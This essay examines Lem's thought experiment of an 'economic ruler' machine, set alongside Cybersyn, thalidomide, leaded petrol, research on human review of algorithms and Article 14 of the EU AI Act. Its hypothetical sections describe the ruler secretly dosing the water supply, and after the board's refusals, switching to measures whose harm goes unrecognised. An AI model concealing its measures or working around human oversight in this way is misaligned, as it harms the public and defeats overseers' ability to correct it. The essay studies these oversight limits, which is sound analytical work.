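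Lem objects that Beer has given up his principle of a factory that runs itself as an organism does. This is a little unfair, since Beer's paper had already put management on a level above the machine. Lem's other objection is stronger. Even with a board above it, the black box will lay off workers or reduce pay whenever the best organisation of the mill requires it, and those are moral decisions. The board might set only a general policy, such as keeping costs down, which the machine could carry out by dismissing two hundred people. Beer could reply that the owners remain responsible, as they do when a human manager dismisses people on their behalf. But a human manager, unlike the black box, can foresee some of what an order will do to people and can object before carrying it out.

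### Asking people or acting alone

Lem then imagines several such mills, whose regulators come from different designers and work for rival corporations. One regulator gets a chance to bankrupt a competitor. If it must always refer such decisions to its human manager, it no longer regulates itself, but if it can act without approval, it will affect people's lives in ways its makers had not fully foreseen. It might even cause an economic collapse by doing its job too well and ruining all its competitors.

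Owners could try to avoid both outcomes by having the box settle routine matters and refer the exceptional ones, an arrangement Lem doesn't discuss here. Suppose the mill takes a thousand decisions a day and the board has time for ten. Somebody has to write a rule to select the ten, and it can use only quantities the mill measures. "Refer any dismissal of more than fifty people" would work, because the mill counts its employees. But no rule could pick out the decision that will close the school in a competitor's town unless somebody had thought to supply figures from that town. The arrangement therefore protects people only against harms the owners have anticipated, whereas Lem was worried about the unanticipated ones.

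Adding rules to the box can also shift harm from one group to another. Lem calls a box that only ensures the mill's survival and one that also accounts for workers and competitors "two completely different devices", and he expects the first to produce more efficiently. If a legislature adds labour law to every mill's basic program, workers will fare better, but competitors or foreign steelmakers may fare worse.

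Suppose the price of steel falls and the mill has to recover 100 a week to stay within its limits. The easiest way is to cut wages by 60 and gain 40 by undercutting other mills. If the law forbids the wage cut, the mill may try to take the whole 100 from its competitors. If the law also protects domestic competitors, the mill may turn to foreign ones. The mill could instead waste less coal, or its owners could accept a smaller profit, and then the rule would be a plain gain. But when the target is fixed and the cheapest remaining way to meet it is to hurt someone whom no rule protects, the harm shifts to them. This is one reason Lem goes on to consider an economic ruler above all the firms.

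### Harm that the box does not represent

Lem writes that the black box does not "know" when it is doing harm or to whom, and that people can't expect it to tell them, because nobody knows its inner states. But the problem doesn't depend on whether anyone knows the inner states. An engineer could fit a box of unknown construction with an alarm that responded to something measurable, such as the number of people on the payroll. And if the box had no input that varied with hardship in a competitor's town, an engineer who understood every wire would still find no signal for it. In *Andy Pickering*, an interview for The Santiago Boys, a podcast about Beer's later work in Chile, Pickering said that Ashby's homeostat "had no representations inside it" and did not try to understand the world.

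Lem supports his worry with a chapter on machines that learn, which Wiener added to *Cybernetics* in 1961. Wiener describes a machine that reviews its recorded games and works out which weights for pieces and mobility would have won most often. After ten to twenty hours, a draughts-playing machine of this general kind, which the engineer Arthur Samuel described, could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener used this example against people who said learning machines were safe because anyone could turn them off. He argued that they would have to know the danger point had come to turn the machine off in time, and that having built it does not guarantee they will. The machine may also work too fast for them to notice.

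Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener advised asking for what we really want rather than what we think we want. The father learns immediately what his wish has done, because a company official comes to his door, but the owners of Lem's mill might collect the profit for years while the mill harmed people they never heard from.

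### Project Cybersyn

Beer later had a chance to apply his ideas to Chile's economy. Salvador Allende's socialist government, elected in 1970, was nationalising banks and major companies. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an official in the state agency that ran them, wrote to Beer, who arrived that November. Their project became known as Cybersyn, for "cybernetic synergy". By then Beer had a new model of a firm or an economy, in which human managers filled the roles he had once meant for the U-machine, so Cybersyn belongs on the consultation side of Lem's dilemma.

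The system had four main parts. A telex network, with radio links where necessary, connected factories to Santiago. A set of statistical programs called Cyberstride examined the incoming figures, usually ten or twelve indices for each plant. One of these measured morale and went down as absenteeism went up. A simulation called Checo would project the economy ten years ahead. Officials would meet in an octagonal operations room, ten metres wide, with the information displayed on its walls.

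When an index changed significantly, the system warned the plant's managers. If the problem lasted beyond an agreed period, the system automatically alerted the next level up. Plants could therefore deal with most disturbances themselves, leaving only the persistent ones to the centre. Had this worked as Beer planned, it would have shown that people can keep control of decisions without being consulted on every one. But it would not have detected harm that no index measured, since a factory could have polluted a river while all its indices stayed normal.

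Beer wanted a computer in every plant, but Chile could not afford them, so the project shared two mainframes in Santiago, an IBM 360/50 and a Burroughs 3500. The permanent version of Cyberstride started in November 1972. Beer estimated that the system then covered about 400 enterprises and seventy per cent of the "socio-industrial economy". Checo never received the daily data that Beer had intended for it, and the operations room, in experimental working order by January 1973, relied on slides prepared in advance and notes posted by hand. No machine was running the economy, so we can learn very little from Cybersyn about how a regulator would act if it did not need human approval.

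Cybersyn's best-known success came in October 1972, when a truckers' strike, which Beer blamed on the CIA, threatened to stop the movement of goods in Chile. The government used the telex network to find shortages and direct the transport it still had. The strike failed, to Beer's delight, but the evidence for how much the network contributed comes mainly from him. *The Cybernetic Brain*, which is sympathetic to Beer, concedes that the give-and-take his model required between levels did not happen during the strike, when the centre gathered information and issued instructions. The episode suggests that fast reports can help a government pursue an aim it has already chosen, in this case defeating a strike, but the strikers had no say in that aim.

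Critics said central control was the purpose of the system. In February 1973 Joseph Hanlon wrote in *New Scientist* that Cybersyn greatly increased power at the top and that many people would see Beer as "the supertechnocrat of them all". Herbert Grosch, of the US National Bureau of Standards, called the concept beastly and denied that Chile could have built what Beer described. Beer insisted that it had. In 1981 Werner Ulrich argued that automatic warnings gave managers no chance to learn which problems they could safely keep to themselves, so workers had less protection from a vindictive superior. He also argued that a system without goals of its own would take its goals from the government.

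Pickering replies that these critics missed the most distinctive part of Beer's model, in which each level could reject the other's plans until they found one that both accepted. But he admits that a government could easily switch this off, as happened during the strike. Chilean workers also hadn't been asked whether they wanted the arrangement.

Beer did look for a way to let the public influence the government's aims. He proposed giving television viewers a dial to turn towards "happy" or "unhappy" during a political broadcast, with the total shown on screen to both viewers and politicians. Because viewers did not have to give a reason, the dials, unlike a dozen production indices, could register a harm that no official had thought to measure. They would still have missed harms that viewers had not noticed and the views of anyone without a dial. Beer's son built ten of them for a trial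 in Chile with fifteen friends, who soon learned to rig the result by agreeing to alternate between approval and disapproval. The government never introduced the dials.

At the end of July 1973, Allende's political opponents sent Beer messages saying that Cybersyn was the best project of Allende's presidency and that they intended to continue it without any "nonsense" about worker participation. The telex lines and programs could have served them as well as they served Allende. The military coup of 11 September ended the project before anyone could try.

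## The economic ruler and its two ways of hiding what it does

In "The Dangers of Electrocracy", a section of *Summa Technologiae*, Lem imagines another black box, placed above the regulators of all the firms, to stop steel mills from ruining each other. He calls rule by such a machine "electrocracy". This economic ruler would program the firms' regulators to obey labour law, treat competitors fairly and eliminate unemployment. Lem says such programming amounts to legislation. He thinks the scheme is possible in theory but would in practice bring a great many problems, which he mildly calls "inconveniences".

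Nobody could build a ruler that foresaw every consequence of its decisions, so the machine would have to learn from its mistakes, and it might put the country through a series of terrible crises on the way. It might also report that its instructions conflict. For example, a country cannot automate its factories and also reduce unemployment unless somebody pays to retrain the workers who lose their jobs. Suppose these problems are solved and, after years of misery for millions of people, the ruler knows far more than all the economists of capitalism put together. Lem says it would still be acting on partial knowledge, and might prevent a new disturbance in a way that shocked everyone, including its designers. He gives two examples, both about the birth rate.

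### A chemical in the drinking water

The economy has settled after many swings, and the ruler is keeping the standard of living high. Its forecasting part then calculates that the population is growing too fast for the country to keep meeting people's needs, so the standard of living will start to fall, perhaps next year, perhaps in thirty years. The ruler also receives information about a chemical that is harmless to health but makes women ovulate less often. A woman who takes it regularly can conceive on only a few days a year instead of more than a hundred. The ruler decides to put tiny doses of it into every water supply in the country.

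Lem introduced the ruler as a machine that would govern only other machines, and he doesn't say how it came to control what people drink. Presumably the waterworks have their own regulators, which the ruler controls.

The plan depends on secrecy. If people heard of it, Lem says, many would drink from rivers and wells, and births would rise again. The ruler can either tell the public and face opposition, or say nothing and preserve the equilibrium "for the common good". Lem calls rule by measures hidden from the ruled "cryptocracy".

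How much the secrecy matters depends on how many people would avoid the water. Suppose that couples who drink it have 1.6 children on average and other couples have 2.4, and that the standard of living holds up as long as the overall average is no more than 2. If a share *s* of couples avoids the treated water, the average is

1.6(1 − *s*) + 2.4*s* = 1.6 + 0.8*s*

which reaches 2 when half of them do. Publication would therefore defeat the measure only if more than half of all couples went to the trouble of fetching other water, or somewhat fewer if the couples who wanted large families were the first to go. Lem's assumption is plausible here because people can escape the measure and have a strong reason to. It would be wrong for a tax on large families, which a government can announce without spoiling the effect. The opposition Lem mentions is a separate obstacle, since people who cannot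 avoid a measure may still vote to stop it.

The ruler's silence can be called knowing concealment, in which a regulator keeps a measure secret because publishing it would defeat it. "Knowing" means only that the machine contains the information that the chemical lowers births and that an announcement would raise them again, and that it stays silent for that reason. It need not be conscious or mean any harm. An engineer who could read everything stored in the machine would find the secret. A much cruder device could arrive at the same policy by repeating whatever had worked. If its records showed that measures failed more often when it had announced them, it would stop making announcements, even without any model of wells or voters.

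### A medicine for tooth decay

Lem next supposes that the designers have taken precautions. The ruler must publish every change it plans, and a board of human advisers can block any of them, as it does with the plan for the water. After a few refusals, the ruler tries to get people to marry later or makes small families financially attractive. If births are still too high, it tries something less direct.

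Lem imagines a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutated gene affects fertility only when it meets another mutated gene, which comes from a baldness medicine that men have taken for years. The ruler detects that population growth is lower where people use the tooth medicine and reports this correlation to the board. The board's scientists test the tooth medicine on animals that have not been given the baldness medicine, and they find no effect on fertility. The ruler encourages people to use the tooth medicine in every way it can. Over time both genes become common and meet more often, and population growth falls.

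The economic ruler has not broken any rules. Lem insists that it is only a device that looks for statistical links among thousands of millions of social phenomena, not an "electronic Satan". It has no information about genes or mutations, so it could not have withheld any. This is unknowing concealment, in which neither the regulator nor anyone else detects what a measure does. The word "concealment" fits a little awkwardly, because nobody is keeping a secret, but the result is much the same for the couples concerned, since something has lowered their fertility and nobody has told them.

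Nothing in this story requires deceit. Deceiving the board would require information the board lacked, but the board has the ruler's correlation as well as its own experiments. The ruler doesn't need self-awareness either, because it compares only figures about the population. Nor does it need information about causes, since a correlation is enough to pick a measure and a fall in births is enough to keep it in use. The ruler could even work without the correlation. Ashby's homeostat came to depend on a glass fibre that no part of it registered. An economic ruler that tried measures at random and kept those that steadied the standard of living might likewise come to depend on a baldness medicine.

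Lem's board is less convincing than his machine. Its members have a report that links a tooth medicine to fewer births, and they can see that the medicine is being promoted by a ruler with a record of trying to lower births. Yet Lem has them drop the matter after one kind of experiment.

### What a trial would find

A version without the genetics makes it easier to see what the board missed. Suppose that the two medicines act directly on the couples who take them, and that the average number of births per couple is as follows:

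| | No baldness medicine | Baldness medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No tooth medicine | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Tooth medicine | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Half of all couples use the baldness medicine, whether or not they use the tooth medicine. Those who use the tooth medicine then average

0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.1

against 2.4 for those who don't. The ruler sees a difference of 0.3 births. A trial of the tooth medicine among couples who take nothing for baldness compares 2.4 with 2.4 and finds no effect. Both results are correct, and the board's mistake is to think that the trial has refuted the correlation.

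If a share *t* of couples uses the tooth medicine, the national average is 2.4 − 0.3*t*, so raising its use from 10% to 90% lowers births from 2.37 to 2.13. The baldness medicine also becomes correlated with fewer births. Its users average 2.4 − 0.6*t*, which is barely below normal at first but falls to 1.86 once 90% of couples use the tooth medicine. The ruler would then have a reason to promote the baldness medicine too. If everybody took both, the average would be 1.8, even though separate trials would have cleared each medicine.

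The board could have caught the effect by testing the tooth medicine on ordinary couples, half of whom would have been taking the baldness medicine anyway. If the number of children per couple has a standard deviation of 1.2, about 250 couples in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 children at the usual 5% significance level. But the board would have to wait until the couples had finished having children, which could take twenty years.

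It could also have looked at combinations. A country with 1,000 medicines has 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to test in advance. But once the ruler has pointed to the tooth medicine, only 999 pairs contain it, and the board can compare births among tooth-medicine users who do and don't take each of the others. Medical researchers already make such comparisons. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, used reports of side effects in a US Food and Drug Administration database to compare patients on aspirin alone, on statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) alone, and on both. *Safety of combined drug use in patients with cardiovascular and cerebrovascular diseases* describes a search of a similar database in the Chinese province of Hubei. The strongest signal was jaundice in patients who took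 amlodipine, for blood pressure, together with the statin atorvastatin, a reaction the researchers did not find in the reference works they checked. Such a signal does not prove that the combination causes the harm, but it gives doctors a combination to investigate. These databases would probably have missed Lem's effect, however, because they contain only reported side effects, and a couple with two children rather than three would have no reason to report that as one.

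Lem's own mechanism works over generations, which makes the effect far harder to find. If one person in a hundred carries each gene and couples form at random, the chance that a man carries one gene and his partner the other is 1 in 10,000. If one in ten carries each, it is 1 in 100. As the genes spread, the effect therefore stays negligible for a long time and then grows quickly. The people it harms may never have taken either medicine, and withdrawing the medicines would not remove the genes. But the genetics also make the beginning of the story less believable. To detect the correlation, the ruler would need records linking medicines to births a generation or more later, and by then the genes would have been spreading for decades without its help.

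### The argument in six premises

Lem does not set his argument out as a list, but he states or assumes each of these premises:

1. *Complexity.* Only a very complex regulator can keep a society stable.
2. *Opacity.* Nobody knows, or can know, how such a regulator works.
3. *Learning by error.* Nobody can give it full knowledge of consequences beforehand, so it must learn from its mistakes.
4. *Partial knowledge.* However much it learns, it acts on incomplete information.
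5. *Use of correlations.* It chooses measures by their statistical links with the quantities it has to keep steady, without investigating causes.
6. *Incomplete rules.* No list of rules written in advance can exclude every harm.

He concludes that the ruler may keep those quantities steady by measures that harm people in ways nobody recognises. The premises support this as a possibility, but they do not establish how often such harm would happen or how bad it would be.

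Complexity matters less than Lem suggests. Ashby's law gives some support to the idea that a society needs a regulator with many responses, but a very simple regulator could do the same damage with the tooth medicine. A clerk with a table of births by medicine, told to promote whichever medicines go with fewer births, would do what the ruler does. Complexity mainly makes the regulator harder to check, because anyone can read the few hundred lines of the clerk's table, while the ruler follows millions of links at once.

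Opacity is the premise most open to challenge, since research may reveal how a machine works even if its builders did not know. If engineers could read the ruler's workings, they would find its plan for the water and its reason for keeping the plan secret. In the case of the tooth medicine, they would find a link between the medicine and the birth rate, which the ruler had already reported, and nothing about genes. Unknowing concealment can therefore continue even if the machine is completely transparent, so Lem's argument for it does not need the claim that nobody can understand the machine. Knowing concealment does depend on opacity, at least once people are suspicious enough to look.

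Letting the ruler learn by error in a computer model or a single province would prevent many of the terrible crises. But a trial in one province reveals only the effects that appear before it ends, and Lem's harms take decades. The ruler also learns only from errors that it registers. If a measure steadies the standard of living but causes an illness that no input reflects, more experience will only make the ruler better at repeating that measure.

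The ruler would almost certainly act on partial knowledge, but so does every government. Lem admits that human managers, too, often do not know the far-reaching consequences of their decisions. Partial knowledge is therefore a reason for caution about anyone who regulates a society, and Lem needs another difference to single out the machine. The best candidate is how widely it searches. A health ministry promotes a tooth medicine because it is good for teeth, and any effect on births is an accident. The ruler searches an enormous number of links for one that lowers births, so it is much more likely to find a medicine that does, and it will then promote that medicine harder than anyone who cared only about teeth.

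The ruler's reliance on correlations gives people little lasting protection, even though many correlations are misleading. Suppose the tooth medicine had no effect on fertility, but better-off couples bought more of it and also had fewer children. Promoting it to everyone else would leave the birth rate unchanged, and a machine that learned from its errors would drop the measure. (Goodhart's law concerns correlations that break down when somebody uses them for control.) Dropping failed measures makes the ruler more dangerous, because the measures that remain are the ones that work. Its causal knowledge is still limited. In Lem's example, it knows that promoting the medicine lowers births, but not how the medicine does so or what else it does. Lem writes that the ruler "does not know (or does not have to know)" the causes, and the words in brackets leave room for a better design. A ruler that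 ran proper trials on people before acting could have found the interaction between the two medicines, but it would still have missed any harm the trials didn't measure.

Lem's point about rules is strongest against those that list particular harms, since no legislator would think to forbid tails. A general rule against altering human heredity would cover both the tails and the tooth medicine. But a rule works only when somebody detects a breach. Although Lem dwells on harms that rule-makers fail to imagine, the designers in the tooth medicine story had foreseen that the ruler might secretly lower births, and had written a rule against it. The rule failed because nobody recognised that the medicine was causing births to fall.

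Lem concedes that his example "smacks of primitivism", and it does rely on quite a coincidence, that two popular medicines each cause a mutation that matters only in combination with the other mutation. He replies that a real ruler would act more indirectly and gradually, which makes the story more realistic but also harder to test, since no one can say what to look for. A better reply is that the ruler could use any such coincidence it found. If one pair of medicines in 100,000 lowered fertility, a country with 1,000 medicines would have about five such pairs, and the ruler could also search foods, taxes and working hours.

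Lem calls his argument a *reductio ad absurdum* of the whole idea of the economic ruler, but his premises show only that an absurd result is possible. The argument is a good answer to anyone who claims that publication rules and human advisers would make the ruler safe. However, someone could accept every step of it and still claim that the ruler would do less hidden harm than ministers and markets already do. That dispute would depend on how much hidden harm human societies produce and how long they take to notice it.

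### Tails, intelligence and two real poisons

Lem closes with two harmful consequences that a society might discover after a hundred years of rising living standards and falling unemployment. One is that every sixth child has a short tail, and the other is a general decline in intelligence.

The tail would be a harmful side effect, of no use to the ruler. In a country with 600,000 births a year, 100,000 babies would have one, and midwives would be talking about it within days, though its cause could stay hidden.

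A decline in intelligence could serve the ruler's purpose. Lem writes that intelligent people cause more problems for the machine's regulatory activity, "which is why it will aim to reduce their number". "Aim" is too strong if the ruler conceals its effects unknowingly. It need not measure intelligence, as long as it keeps the policies that are followed by fewer disturbances and some of those policies happen to make people duller. In *Dialogues*, Lem's Philonous says that repressive governments similarly make a society easier to manage by reducing what its members can do. The decline would be hard to see, because nobody notices a few points' difference in an average, and testers periodically rescale intelligence tests to keep the average score at 100.

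Lem supports the tooth medicine example with thalidomide, a scandal only a few years old when he wrote. The German company Chemie-Grünenthal released it as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon began giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, the drug was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, most strikingly of the arms and legs. In 1961 the doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified the drug as the cause, and by 1962 it was off the market in most of the world.

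Animal tests failed here, as they do in Lem's story. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* reports that routine screening on rodents found the drug non-toxic, so nobody expected it to harm human embryos. Lem's scientists miss the effect because their animals have not taken the baldness medicine. With thalidomide, part of the trouble was that mice are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys. Even after doctors knew what to look for, tests on many strains and species produced malformations "only occasionally", according to the toxicologist James Schardein, quoted in *Are animal models predictive for humans?* The timing of the harm is a closer parallel to the tooth medicine. Vargesson writes that thalidomide damages the embryo only between about the 20th and the 36th day after fertilisation. Like Lem's medicine, it needed a second condition to do this harm, so a trial on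 adults who were not pregnant would have found no malformations, however many people took part.

Doctors caught thalidomide within a few years because the malformations were severe and unusual and appeared months after the mother took the drug. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* credits "alert practitioners" with the discovery. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, the physician handling the application at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval despite pressure to grant it. She did not know about the malformations, but she had seen reports of nerve damage in patients and was worried about pregnancy. Her decision shows that human reviewers can sometimes stop a harm they haven't recognised, if they are willing to refuse because of a different warning sign.

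Leaded petrol is much closer to Lem's decline in intelligence. Producers began adding a lead compound to motor fuel in 1922. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, soon fell ill from it. Four-fifths of those affected had convulsions and five died, but production resumed after a brief pause. People therefore knew from the start that large doses of lead were poisonous, but they did not recognise what small doses were doing to children who seemed healthy. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* notes that in the 1970s the US Centers for Disease Control set the threshold for concern at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, roughly the level at which children begin to show visible symptoms. The threshold is now 3.5. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, convincing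 evidence that lower exposures reduce intelligence arrived only in 1979, 57 years after the first leaded petrol. Herbert Needleman and his colleagues had measured the lead in the teeth of children without symptoms and found that those with more lead had lower scores.

An estimate of the total effect took another four decades. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) calculated in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824,097,690 IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970. More than 170 million of them had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children. The total is less precise than its nine digits suggest. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers predicted earlier levels, including those of the worst-affected group, from sales of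 leaded petrol. They then converted blood levels into IQ points using results from other studies. The broad conclusion is much safer, because childhood blood lead levels fell closely in step with leaded petrol sales in the years when researchers measured both.

This harm lasted so long partly because almost everyone was exposed. Among Americans born between 1951 and 1980, over 90% had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as children, so doctors had no large unexposed group to compare them with. The average loss was below six IQ points in every age group, which a parent or teacher would have struggled to notice in any one child. For children with over 30 micrograms per decilitre, McFarland and colleagues put the average loss at 7.4 points. That was enough to move some children with low scores into the range of intellectual disability, but no one could tell the cause from a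 low score alone. Lem's ruler would create the same conditions if it spread a measure through the whole country at once.

No machine caused either disaster. The two cases show that unrecognised harm can reach millions of people and last for decades, but they also count against assuming that human decision-makers are safer. They provide no evidence for the most distinctive part of Lem's argument, that a regulator would seek out harmful measures because they steady the quantities it monitors. Oil companies added lead to make engines run better and gained nothing from children's lower scores, so discovering the harm gave nobody a new reason to continue. By contrast, if the board of Lem's ruler discovered the truth about the tooth medicine and withdrew it, births would eventually rise, and the ruler would register the rise as a disturbance to correct.

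## Publication rules and the human power to halt the regulator

Lem describes two safeguards against the economic ruler. It must publish the changes it intends to make, and a board of human advisers can halt a change with what he calls a "safety brake". Lem raises four objections to the brake, most of them in a sentence or two. He says less about publication, mainly that the ruler cannot publish what it has no information about.

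Publication works well against knowing concealment, because a measure that depends on secrecy fails once the ruler announces it, whatever the board decides. In other cases, its effect depends heavily on what the ruler has to publish. Few people would care about a notice that the government will subsidise a tooth medicine. If the notice added that the purpose was to reduce births, people would argue about it, even though nobody knew about the genes. Lem's rule covers intended changes but doesn't mention their purposes. Requiring the ruler to publish purposes would help with some unknowing concealment, but a ruler that kept whatever measures steadied the quantities it regulates might have no recorded purpose to publish.

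Citizens may also be unable to read every published change. Spending one minute on each of 10,000 changes would take a citizen about 167 hours. Somebody has to read them on the public's behalf, and this could be the board's job.

### Ten harmful decisions in ten thousand

Lem objects first that few cases will be as clear as the drinking water, so the board will usually not know whether to halt the machine. He also objects that frequent halts would make the regulation "rather illusory" and could throw society into chaos. If the board acts on slight suspicion, it will stop many harmless decisions, but waiting for strong evidence will let harmful ones through.

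Suppose that the ruler makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 10 are harmful. The board examines all of them, halts 90% of the harmful ones and mistakenly halts 5% of the harmless ones:

harmful decisions halted = 0.9 × 10 = 9

harmless decisions halted = 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Only about one halt in 57 prevents harm, and one harmful decision still goes ahead. These figures assume that every decision is either harmful or harmless and that the board examines each with equal care. The 90% figure is probably too high if Lem's first objection is right.

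These numbers don't imply chaos, since about 95% of the decisions go ahead. Halting the others might cause chaos if they were urgent because, as Lem's Philonous pointed out, a late correction can make a swing worse. Otherwise, the power to halt decisions is worth having if the average harm it prevents is more than about 55 times as bad as a mistaken halt. That would easily be true if the harms were like a drug in the water supply and the mistakes were like a late order for coal.

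A second panel could reduce the mistakes. If it re-examined the 509 halted decisions with the same error rates, it would confirm about 8 of the harmful ones and 25 of the harmless ones, so one halt in four would be justified. Roughly one more harmful decision would go ahead. This assumes that the panels make their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same animal tests, for example, both would clear the tooth medicine.

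### How well people check decisions

Real reviewers often have very little time. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles that the court had decided without a defence from the debtor. Court attorneys spent about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects so serious that the creditor should not have won, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award. The audit doesn't show what share of bad cases the court caught, because it covered only cases that had passed. The researchers' own assistants took 14 minutes per case, and at that rate Lem's board would need about 2,350 hours to review 10,000 decisions.

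*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. Supervisors who watch only the overall results can cover more cases, but they notice harm to individuals late.

Reviewers may also trust a machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI program. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced readers.

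A larger experiment tested whether reviewers treat good and bad advice differently. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had no help, some had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a program that used both and strongly favoured men. Although the researchers told participants which kind of program they had, participants followed the discriminatory program as often as the other one, in about 55% of cases. Choosing at random would have matched the advice about half the time, so participants deferred little to either program.

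A board like that would be useless as a filter. If it overrode 45% of proposals, whether harmful or not, it would halt 4 or 5 of the ten harmful decisions and about 4,500 harmless ones. One in a thousand of the decisions it passed would still be harmful, the same rate as if it had chosen at random.

People can also err by overriding good advice. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, participants in one experiment predicted more accurately with an algorithm's help than without it, but still did much worse than the algorithm alone. The review also reports that judges often override recommendations and that some of them do better than the algorithm. Automation bias is therefore a risk for Lem's board, but not inevitable. The evidence is also a little remote from actual government, since most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, according to *Human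 oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

The best field evidence is more encouraging. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult an algorithm that used past records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would end up in foster care. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the agency investigated the same share of families. Grimon and Mills calculated that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but could not test this directly because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself.

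The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, including the details of the latest allegation, and they knew what kind of harm they were looking for. Lem's board has neither advantage in the tooth medicine case. The social workers also made the decisions themselves, with the algorithm's advice, whereas Lem's machine makes the decisions and people may object.

### Whose interests the board serves

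Lem's third objection is that it is "highly unclear" whom the board would represent. In his example, President Kennedy is the ruler, who proposes free health care and pensions, and Congress is the board that halts him. Lem simplifies the history. The United States had had public pensions since the 1930s, and Kennedy's bill, which the Senate rejected in 1962, would have given hospital insurance only to the elderly. But the example illustrates his point well, because Congress stops a measure that Lem evidently thought beneficial.

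It also shows that the first calculation assumes everyone agrees on which ten decisions are harmful. If a measure takes 100 from factory owners and gives it to their workers, a board of owners will count it among the ten, but a board of workers won't. More careful review cannot settle this disagreement. Elections help somewhat, since voters can replace a board that halts what they want. Congress did pass hospital insurance for the elderly in 1965, after an election had changed its membership and a year after Lem's book came out.

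An employer's interests can outweigh a reviewer's own judgement. In interviews and workshops after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Only 13 volunteers took part in this stage, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the attitude is. But the main experiment gave people a similar motive, because it paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the discriminatory program predicted performance slightly better than the fair one.

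A board may also lack the power to act on its judgement, whereas Lem's advisers can at least stop the machine. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but given it no power to change how the algorithm was used.

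### What is left after a refusal

The fourth objection is that a ruler halted "once, twice, or three times" will probably develop a new strategy for reaching the same target. The new strategy may be acceptable, since a government could publicly defend later marriage and rewards for small families. The problem arises when these measures do not reduce births enough.

Suppose that 100 measures would meet the target. Sixty are recognisably objectionable, like the drug in the water. Ten are acceptable. The other thirty are harmful in ways nobody recognises. The ruler picks at random, and the board blocks all sixty objectionable measures and nothing else. Forty remain, so the chance that the ruler ends up with a hidden harm is

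30/(30 + 10) = 75%

Without the board, the chance of a hidden harm would have been only 30%, but the chance of an objectionable measure would have been 60%. The board therefore reduces the chance of a bad measure from 90% to 75%, while making it more likely that the harm is one nobody recognises. This doesn't require any cunning. A machine that worked through its list in random order until the board stopped objecting would give the same result. (Whether a machine would resist the board itself, or try to gain power over it, is a separate issue.)

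The 75% figure depends on the invented ratio of thirty hidden harms to ten acceptable measures. Reversing the ratio would make it 25%. The figure also assumes that the ruler chooses at random. A ruler that preferred familiar measures, or ones with small effects, might do better.

Better detection helps, but it has to be much better. If the board learns to recognise a share *d* of the thirty hidden harms, the chance becomes

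30(1 − *d*)/(30(1 − *d*) + 10)

Recognising half of them reduces the chance from 75% to 60%. The board has to recognise two-thirds to get it down to 50%, and eight-ninths to get it down to 25%.

Relaxing the target may be easier. Suppose the ruler has to achieve only half the reduction in births, and sixty milder measures also become strong enough, fifty of them acceptable and ten harmful in hidden ways. The unblocked list then has sixty acceptable measures and forty harmful ones, so the chance of choosing a harmful one falls to 40% without any improvement in the board. Milder measures might not be safer, but a looser target gives the ruler more to choose from. The board could also refuse every measure and let the standard of living fall a little. But Lem's advisers can only reject particular measures, and the ruler keeps looking because nobody has told it that it may miss the target.

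### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law now contains something close to Lem's human power to halt the regulator. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text with amendments up to 27 July 2026.

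The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

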